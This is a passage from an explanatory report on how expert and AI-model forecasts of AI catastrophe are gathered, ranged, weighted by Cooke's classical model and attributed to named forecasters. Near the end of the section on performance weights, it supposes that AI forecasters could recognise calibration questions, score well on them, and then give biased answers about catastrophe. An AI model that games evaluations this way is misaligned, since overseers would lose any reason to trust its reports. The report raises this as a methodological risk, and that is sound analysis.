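The 49% to 51% split doesn't cover the forecasts of catastrophe, because an expert gives only one probability for a yes-or-no event. An analyst could still apply the formula, since an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), but the result would mislead when the probabilities are low. If one expert says 0.01% and another says 5%, the formula attributes about 97% of the variance to uncertainty and 3% to disagreement, although the experts differ by a factor of 500. For rare catastrophes, the individual probabilities are a better guide to disagreement.

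### Ranges that look alike

LEAP's charts show a median line with bands around it. The bands mark the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' individual medians, so they show how much the experts disagree but not how unsure each expert is. Murphy and colleagues warn that the bands are not confidence intervals, though many readers will take them for that.

The same survey also gives two other ranges. One runs from the median of the experts' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles. The other is the middle half of the pooled distribution.

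| Quantity | Middle half of the experts' medians | Typical expert's own range | Middle half of the pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours involving generative AI, 2030 | 9–30% | 9–28% | 7–35% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 10–40% | 8–35% | 7–46% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 10–50% | 10–43% | 8–54% |

The numbers are similar but measure different things. For work hours, the 30% means that a quarter of the experts have a best guess of 30% or more, not that the panel sees a one-in-four chance of the outcome exceeding 30%. The pooled distribution gives a one-in-four chance of the outcome exceeding 35%, which is higher because it includes the chance that experts with low best guesses are wrong. The pooled distribution is therefore the range to use for planning, and the spread of medians is the one to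 use for measuring how much the experts disagree.

A real confidence interval can be much narrower than any of these. On average, the experts forecast that 23% of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of AI's development. (The first release misreported this as the chance of rapid progress, an error the institute later corrected in *Introducing LEAP*.) The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 22.1% to 23.7%, while the middle half of the experts' answers spans 10% to 30%. The interval is narrow because the panel is large. With enough panelists, organisers could estimate an average very precisely however much the experts disagreed.

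### The risk forecasts of 2026

In its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute published their median forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians without any assumption about progress, which are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

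These highlights give medians without quartiles, so readers can't tell whether the experts nearly agreed on 2% or were split between one in a million and one in three. The institute's account of their written reasons describes one disagreement, over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

The institute also used the individual answers to calculate how much of the total risk each respondent attributed to AI, dividing their probability of an AI-related catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Readers could not have worked out these figures reliably from the medians, because the median of a set of ratios often differs from the ratio of the medians. In the rapid case the two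 happen to match, since the medians are 10% and 15%, and 10% divided by 15% is two-thirds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, launched in September 2026. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its key sources. The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family, and publishes each model's forecast beside the unweighted median.

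| Probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts' median, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts' median, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts' median, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO median of four models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because the panel is so small, a reader can work out much more from these three numbers than from the median alone. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the forecasts from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro must add up to about 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below about 4.5%. Three of the four forecasts are therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's is well below them. The mean must be about 5.3%,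 since 1.5, 12 and 7.5 add up to 21.

Naming the models makes the forecasts partly attributable, because anyone can look up what Opus 5 forecast, read its reasons and compare its record on other questions. But a model has no reputation to protect, and its developer is not endorsing the number. The four models also come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably learned from much of the same text, so the range from 1.5% to 7.5% may understate how uncertain the forecast is. The institute argues that the models should be taken seriously because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. That result is good evidence of skill on questions that have already been resolved, but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe by 2050.

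### A spread over degrees of harm

In the 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, participants divided their probability for each of 24 risks, such as false information or cyberattacks, among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri reports the panel's mean probability for each level and a mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5.

Two risks can have the same mean severity but different distributions. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both have a mean severity of 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competition 16.6%. The rest of the probability for competition must therefore be slightly higher on the severity scale, on average, than the rest for dangerous capabilities. An official could treat the two risks alike if the goal were to reduce the typical harm, but would give priority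 to dangerous capabilities if it were to avoid the worst outcomes.

Saeri also gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the panel's mean of 21.5%. Unlike LEAP's bands, this is a confidence interval, so it doesn't contain 95% of the experts' answers or measure how far the panel could be from the truth.

Experts put substantial probability on the middle of the scale as well as on catastrophe. Saeri reads this as uncertainty about how large the harm will be rather than whether it will occur. The averages fit that reading, but they would look the same if half the panel were certain of moderate harm and the other half of catastrophe. To distinguish the two, an analyst needs the individual answers to separate uncertainty from disagreement, as in LEAP. Saeri has put the study's data online, so others can check.

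The scale's top level is also too broad for anyone interested in extinction. In MIT FutureTech's published version, level 5 runs from more than a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity, and from $100 billion in damage to more than $10 trillion. An expert who fears a financial crisis and an expert who fears human extinction can both put 20% on level 5, and the published distribution will show them in agreement.

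The result for safeguards depends less on where the scale ends. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would adopt pragmatic measures against the risks, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though all 24 remained above 5%. Since the experts used the same scale for both scenarios, the comparison gives some indication of how much they expect such measures to help, even if the individual estimates are rough.

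Many of the study's experts are listed as co-authors, others appear in the acknowledgements, and some chose to remain anonymous. The organisers removed identities from the answers, so readers can judge the make-up of much of the panel but cannot link any forecast to a particular member.

### What individual answers add

A panel that repeats its questions also needs individual answers because its median can change when its members do. If three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20%, and someone at 10% replaces the expert at 1%, the median rises from 5% to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. Engelberg, Manski and Williams, in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, document this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists. They recommend following individual forecasters' predictions over time, and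 warn against reading trends from the aggregate when nobody knows why people join or leave.

LEAP faces the same problem because the number of experts who completed its survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds. Its organisers can deal with it because they know how each person answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before the eighth survey, in April and May 2026. A higher median alone could have come from a change in who answered, but comparing each person's earlier and later answers can rule that out. AIRO's median has the same problem. It comes from the four models that score highest at the time, so it can rise because a more pessimistic model has replaced an optimistic one.

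Organisers can let outsiders track individual forecasters without naming them. The Philadelphia Fed's *Individual Forecasts* provides answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1968, with an identification number in place of each forecaster's name. Readers can link one person's answers across surveys, check who tends to be right and compute any aggregate they like. A panel on AI risk could do the same, although its members might be easier to recognise. Colleagues could probably guess some of the names if a dataset included each person's profession, employer and written reasons, so the organisers would have to leave out some of that detail.

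Individual answers are also the best way to find out what a disagreement is about. Researchers who studied AI's economic effects in 2026 treated the future of AI capabilities and the consequences of progress as separate questions. They asked how far AI would advance, and then what would happen to growth, productivity, participation in the workforce and inequality if it did. An overall growth forecast mixes the two:

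expected growth = (chance of rapid progress × growth if progress is rapid) + (chance of slower progress × growth if progress is slower)

Two economists can both expect growth of 3% a year yet disagree about how likely rapid progress is and what it would do. Suppose both expect 2% growth without rapid progress. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 12% growth, while the second gives it a 50% chance and thinks it would bring 4%. A chart of the panel's overall forecasts would show no disagreement between them, but if both became certain of rapid progress, the first would forecast 12% and the second 4%.

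With each person's answers to both parts, an analyst can test what the experts disagree about. The analyst gives every expert the panel's average chance of rapid progress, keeps each expert's own growth figures and recalculates the overall forecasts. If the spread nearly disappears, the experts mainly disagreed about the technology, and evidence about AI capabilities could bring their forecasts closer. If the spread remains or grows, as it would for these two economists, they disagree about how the economy would respond, and better measurements of AI capabilities would not settle that. The medians for each part are not enough for this test, because they don't show which chance of rapid progress goes with which growth figure. LEAP's ninth survey contains the same kind of paired answers about catastrophe, so its organisers could find out how much of the disagreement about AI risk is about the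 speed of AI progress.

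## Weighting experts by their performance

An analyst who has every expert's answers must still decide whether to weight them equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts on questions with known answers. His method, called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well on the test when combining their judgments on questions that nobody can answer yet. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

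Cooke calls the test items calibration questions or seed variables. They come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, while the experts do not. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe a study for an investment firm that wanted forecasts of rents on its own properties. The study's calibration questions were about office rents in large Dutch cities.

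### From ten answers to a weight

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Each expert answers every question, including the ones the client cares about, with a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These work like LEAP's percentiles, but the outer two are further apart, so the expert is 90% sure that the truth lies between them.
2. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which measures how well the stated probabilities fit the true answers.
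3. The analyst scores each expert's information, which measures how narrow the ranges are.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores. The product is the expert's weight, unless the accuracy score is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero.
5. The analyst rescales the weights to sum to 1 and takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, a linear pool.

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the best score when the pool is tested on the calibration questions as if it were one more expert.

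The three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would get a T at least as large as the one observed.

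Take an expert who answers ten questions, and whose true values fall 0, 5, 4 and 1 in the four bins. The last three bins contribute 0.053, −0.047 and 0.069, which add up to 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives a T of 1.5 and a score of 0.68. Other results give very different scores:

| True values in the four bins | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
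| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 is overconfident, since six of the ten true values fall outside ranges that should miss only one. The expert with 0, 0, 9 and 1 has ranges of a reasonable width but guesses too low every time. The expert whose ranges catch all ten values loses points for caution and scores 0.55, because ranges meant to miss one value in ten should occasionally miss one.

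Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, and defends the number as a compromise, because experts' patience is limited. Large differences are common, however. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 panels and found that the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

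The information score compares each expert's distribution with a flat one. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains the true value and all the experts' quantiles, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that bin k covers, the information score is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

averaged over the questions. Suppose the extended interval runs from −10 to 110. An expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 divides it into four equal bins and scores 0.37. An expert who answers 35, 50 and 65, a range half as wide, scores 0.95.

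Now suppose that the expert with an accuracy of 0.68 always gives the wide ranges and the expert with 0.002 always gives the narrow ones. Multiplying each expert's accuracy by their information gives about 0.25 and 0.0017, so in a panel of two the overconfident expert gets less than 1% of the weight, and an accuracy cut-off above 0.002 would reduce that to zero. Cooke designed the scores so that narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Within a panel, information usually varies by less than a factor of three, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude.

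### Scores that reward honesty

Experts who know that a formula will set their influence might adjust their answers to suit it. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe.

Some natural-looking rules fail this standard. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance, reports r, and pays a penalty equal to the distance between r and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r. It is lowest when r is zero, so the forecaster does best by reporting no risk. The squared distance is a strictly proper penalty. Its expected value is 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r², which is lowest when r is 0.3, the probability the forecaster believes.

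The classical model scores an expert's whole set of answers at once, by comparing expected with observed shares. Cooke does not set the weights by adding up squared penalties, because such a rule can reward honesty without rewarding expertise. For example, an expert who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same total penalty whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin.

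Cooke and Goossens state that the resulting weights are strictly proper asymptotically, meaning that with a large number of calibration questions, an expert maximises their expected weight if and only if they give the quantiles they believe. The guarantee depends on the cut-off, though the analyst can choose its value, and Cooke's proofs assume that the expert regards the questions as independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes critics' objection that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule. This is compatible with Cooke's result, which holds only for a large number of questions, and ten are too few.

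### Names in one list, scores in another

Cooke and Goossens want a study's data to be open to peer review, including the experts' names and assessments. The documentation of every study in the Delft database gives the experts' names and qualifications, each individual's answers, the true values and the scores. But the open literature does not link the names to the answers. The property study, for example, lists its experts as "Portfol1" to "Riskan2". *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), says the data from before and after 2006 are on Cooke's website, and Cooke and Goossens describe the older data as anonymised. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) also presents individual judgments and weights anonymously.

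A reader of the property study can see that Portfol1 had an accuracy score of 0.33 and received all the weight, that Riskan1 scored 0.00006, and how the result would change if either were removed. Colleagues might well guess who they are, since the panel consisted of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts. If a client asks which expert gave "crazy assessments", Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to suggest that the client think twice, and then to answer.

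The analyst and the client therefore know which expert gave each judgment, while everyone else can see the judgments but not who gave them. Readers still learn more than they do from the AI panels, which publish anonymous answers without any record of the experts' performance. People often want a name to help them decide whether to trust an answer, and a score partly serves that purpose without identifying the expert.

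Experts also have to accept less under this method than they would in a consensus. They agree on the procedure before anyone knows the result, and none of them has to adopt the result as a personal belief.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

Cooke and Goossens compared the methods on 45 panels. The performance-weighted pool had a better combined score (accuracy times information) than both the equally weighted pool and the best single expert in 27 panels, and in another 15 it gave all the weight to the best expert. But these comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes this, and also criticizes scoring the methods with the same formula that produces the weights.

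Colson and Cooke used cross-validation to avoid scoring the pools on the same questions that set the weights. For each of 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, they set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scored the pools on the remaining 20%. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.001.

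The advantage of performance weighting is smaller on new questions. The performance-weighted pool's combined score is typically 3.4 times that of the equally weighted pool when the same questions are used to set and judge the weights, but 1.4 times in the cross-validation. Its statistical accuracy score is only about 75% of the equally weighted pool's, but its combined score is higher because its information score is twice as high. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies and found the same pattern. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

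Cooke answers that accuracy scores routinely vary by orders of magnitude, so a gap of this size is small, while doubling the information roughly halves the width of the ranges. That may be a good trade for someone planning flood defences or a vaccination campaign, but it is less attractive for catastrophic risk, where the main danger is that the truth lies outside the range.

Other researchers have tested the weights by leaving out one question at a time. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. They also report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the sample to 40. Cooke replies that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question always favours the experts who did badly on it. In his example, one expert gives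 a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each gets half the weight, and their pooled forecast gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled forecast gives heads 68%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32%.

The example shows a real bias, which should also affect tests that leave out two questions in ten, so the 26 wins may understate the method's advantage. But the example also shows that the weights are fragile, since a single observation can quadruple one expert's influence relative to another's.

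The objection to the scoring measure is harder to answer. Within a panel, accuracy dominates the combined score because experts differ so much in accuracy. The two pools are similarly accurate, so information determines which scores higher, and a reader who cares mainly about accuracy could prefer the lower-scoring one. Colson and Cooke cite a test on a different measure, in which Eggstaff and others compared 75 million predictions and found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of them. Colson and Cooke add that the method is not meant to produce accurate medians.

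Cooke and colleagues also compared medians on the calibration questions. A plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling their full distributions. Weighting by performance reduced the error by only about another tenth.

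Another worry is that high scorers were just lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the shuffled panels should have had experts as good as the real ones and scores that varied as much. They did not, and the probability of such a result by chance was between one in a million and one in a trillion. Some experts are better than others at this task, at least across questions from one field in one study.

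Calleo criticizes the calibration questions because many studies ask for the same quantity in several places, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. A worldwide surge in violence could push most of the true values above an expert's medians at once, so an expert with sensible ranges could look like the one with 0, 0, 9 and 1. Calleo estimates that the 21 calibration questions in a study of political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In simulations, a threshold that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Correcting the scores made them fairer to individual experts, but forecasts using the corrected weights were no better than those using the original weights, and sometimes slightly worse.

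Calleo re-analysed 45 published studies with 453 experts and found that one or two people usually received most of the weight, and that 75% of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05. In the political violence study, all 15 scored experts were below 0.001, yet one received 98% of the weight, because the method gives the most weight to the best expert available even when none is good. Colson and Cooke found that the advantage of performance weights over equal weights was much smaller in panels whose best expert scored below 0.05.

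Cooke and Goossens tell clients that an expert with zero weight was not useless, because others on the panel had already contributed the same knowledge. That is plausible when experts share a theory and differ in skill. But if Field is right that some experts see AI as a controllable tool and others see it as an uncontrollable agent, giving one person all the weight could remove one of those views from the panel figure.

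### How AI forecasters have done

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose participants disagreed widely in their long-run forecasts of extinction, also asked short-run questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

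Both groups underestimated AI. The institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
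| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly less wrong here, but they may not be better judges of technology in general. The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both results would follow if experts simply expected more progress in their own fields than superforecasters did.

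An organiser who had used only the AI results as calibration questions would therefore have given more weight to the experts, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Using all 38 questions would have given neither group an advantage. The four AI results also illustrate Calleo's point about dependence, because they all reflect faster progress in the same kind of system and may count as little more than one unexpected result.

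Individual forecasters did not beat simple formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts, which treats forecasters equally and requires no test of their skill, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

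The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters differed in their views about long-term risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's best short-run forecasters were therefore not concentrated among either the most worried or the least worried participants. This does not show that skill fails to carry over to long-range questions, since nobody knows the right answers to those.

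Performance weights therefore seem unlikely to settle the argument. Because the correlation is near zero, weights spread over many people should leave the panel figure roughly where it was. But the classical model usually puts the weight on one or two people, and the figure could then land almost anywhere between one in a million and 37%.

### Could performance weights work for AI risk?

Cooke and Goossens say the method requires that performance on the calibration questions be relevant to the questions of interest. If an analyst can't find such questions, they say, the panel should have a more modest aim, such as surveying opinion in the field. Even questions from the right field can fail to meet this requirement. In a study of space debris, the calibration questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in past years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady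 growth, but the true numbers varied randomly.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) prefers calibration questions about the future to questions about the past. There are plenty of these for AI, because benchmark scores, spending and incident counts all become known within months, but their relevance to catastrophe is questionable. Someone who thinks advanced AI is safe and someone who thinks it will kill everyone may expect the same benchmark scores next year, in which case the scores can't show who is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

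Small probabilities also make it hard to compare experts by their records. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 similar, independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If the first expert is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If the second is right, the chance is 90%. Seeing none of the 100 events happen therefore favours the second expert by only about two and a half to one. Ten questions would be almost useless, and few fields have hundreds of comparable near-catastrophes to ask about.

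The method looks more promising for the quantities that feed into a risk estimate. LEAP already collects experts' 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If an expert is well calibrated, about 25% of the true answers should fall into each of the four ranges these percentiles create, so LEAP's organisers could calculate accuracy scores as the questions resolve. The scores would show how well experts forecast AI adoption or capability, and an analyst could use them to weight experts on those parts of a model while weighting them equally on what happens afterwards.

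SaferAI's models of cyber risk are another candidate, since they split an attack into steps that experts estimate separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that this would still be hard because even cybersecurity has poor data on past incidents, and few people know both the risk domain and AI well. The paper also leaves open whether superforecasters could stand in for such experts on technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

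Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI risk that uses performance weights. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol to reduce overconfidence, and SaferAI's simulation then draws on each expert equally often. The effort required is probably part of the reason. Hanea and Nane call the classical model fairly demanding, and Cooke and Goossens say most of their studies took one to three person-months, including time spent finding calibration questions.

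A panel of AI models would avoid much of that burden, because a model can answer hundreds of calibration questions without getting tired. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to the answers of several language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though they did not score best on every measure. The study did not estimate risks, but AIRO's organisers could try the same approach in place of an unweighted median. Jackson and colleagues warn that such a panel would be circular, because the models would be assessing systems much like themselves. They add that more capable models may recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that could identify the calibration questions might earn a high weight by answering them well, then give a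 biased answer about catastrophe.

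## Putting names to estimates

Cooke's method gives readers an expert's score without the expert's name, while public debate about AI risk usually gives them a famous name and a number but no track record. Readers can use the name to build that record by comparing an estimate with what the same person said last year and, if the question ever resolves, counting it for or against them. They can also look up what the person knows and who pays them. Researchers who matched named inflation forecasts to the forecasters' careers, for example, found that people who had worked at a central bank were less likely to predict deflation.

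But experts may answer differently when they know their names will appear, and evidence from economics suggests that this does not always make their answers more accurate.

### Named votes on AI and financial risk

The Clark Center's *Finance Panel* has more than 40 finance professors and works like the centre's panels of economists. Each professor agrees, disagrees or is uncertain about a statement and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. In September 2026 the centre asked them about AI and financial risk. The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), a column published with the poll, mentions P(doom) but focuses on overvalued shares, concentrated investment and circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. The votes are therefore not evidence about extinction, but they show how names and comments help readers.

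Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* printed six of the responses. Steve Kaplan and Loretta Mester both voted "agree" on whether the money riding on AI endangers the wider economy. Mester warned about stock indices dominated by a few companies that are taking on more debt. Kaplan wrote that the answer is probably yes, but that the expected benefits make the gamble "extremely favorable". A tally would count their votes as the same answer, but a regulator would draw opposite conclusions from their comments. Readers can also look up that Mester ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland until 2024, and may therefore give her view of financial stability more weight.

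Darrell Duffie agreed that circular financing adds to the risk, because the feedback between those who provide funds and those who use them makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker disagreed because loans from chip suppliers keep losses inside the AI industry and away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey was uncertain. Circular financing reminded him of the telecom suppliers that lent to their customers in 1999, but he noted that Nvidia's loans are small compared with its cash flow. If AI investment collapses, observers could check whether the losses reached the banks and use the comments to see whose reasoning the outcome supports. The votes alone would be hard to score, since "agree" is not a probability and the statements have no deadline.

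### Following one forecaster

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how much readers can learn from dated forecasts by the same people. This small research group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The group lists forecasts by two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for the year by which there is a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It now defines AGI as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

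| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median fell by 29 years and Kokotajlo's by one, so the average of the two fell by 15. Someone who had seen only the average might have concluded that both had been far too cautious. Lifland also gave reasons for his estimates. In 2021 he was correcting for a suspicion that people who go into AI safety tend to expect AGI soon, and in 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

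Some early entries in the record are reconstructed from forecasts of related events, and Kokotajlo's figure for late 2020 referred to a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

Attaching names to estimates also shows that people who publish a forecast together may not share the same estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* asks whether the team really expected things to move as fast as in the scenario, and answers "sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028, while they were writing the scenario, and Lifland's was 2031. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, which can be earlier than the median when the later possibilities stretch over decades.

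In 2026 the project began to publish regular updates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was a faster trend in the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long those tasks would need to be for an automated coder, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. Readers can therefore accept the measured trend without accepting his personal judgment, or the reverse.

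The AI Futures Project's August update has separate sections by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead, who all use the same computer model but trust it to different degrees. Kokotajlo mostly accepted its date for the automated coder, with slightly less uncertainty than in the model's forecast, because three methods of extrapolation had given similar answers. Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the previous model and thought events had since supported it. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog found it "very odd" to see these forecasts side by side and asked whether the three were failing to persuade each other. They may have been, but a single merged forecast would have hidden their disagreement from readers.

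By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the 2027 forecast was a report by METR, which measures AI capabilities. They inferred from it that AI was already speeding up progress at one company by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4% with Kokotajlo's settings, and no higher with the other authors' settings. Readers can take a surprise of this size into account when they judge a forecaster's next estimate, although one such surprise doesn't discredit the forecaster.

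Putting a name to each forecast doesn't help much if the question changes. The updates cover several milestones, and in August the authors decided to start assuming in their forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Their earlier material had implied that they allowed for government action and other delays, but some of them had not. Anyone comparing a January forecast with an August one has to work out how much of the difference comes from new evidence and how much from the new assumption.

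Readers can also attach the wrong name to an estimate. The project complains that four newspapers, including the *Guardian*, presented the default forecast on its website as Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's settings. The mistake mattered because their medians for AGI were about four years apart at the time. The project later changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

### Personal estimates of doom

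Personal estimates of extinction risk rarely come with much documentation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists P(doom) figures for twelve well-known people. The list includes the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%), Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Yann LeCun (below 0.01%), and the investor Marc Andreessen (0%). Grey and Segerie warn that the figures don't share a definition or date.

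The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on AI alignment at OpenAI. The figure comes from a 2023 post, where it was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20%. The list also gives Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, from the same year, gives him 50%. Hinton may have changed his mind, or one figure may be his own impression and the other an estimate that allows for colleagues' opinions, but a bare list can't show which.

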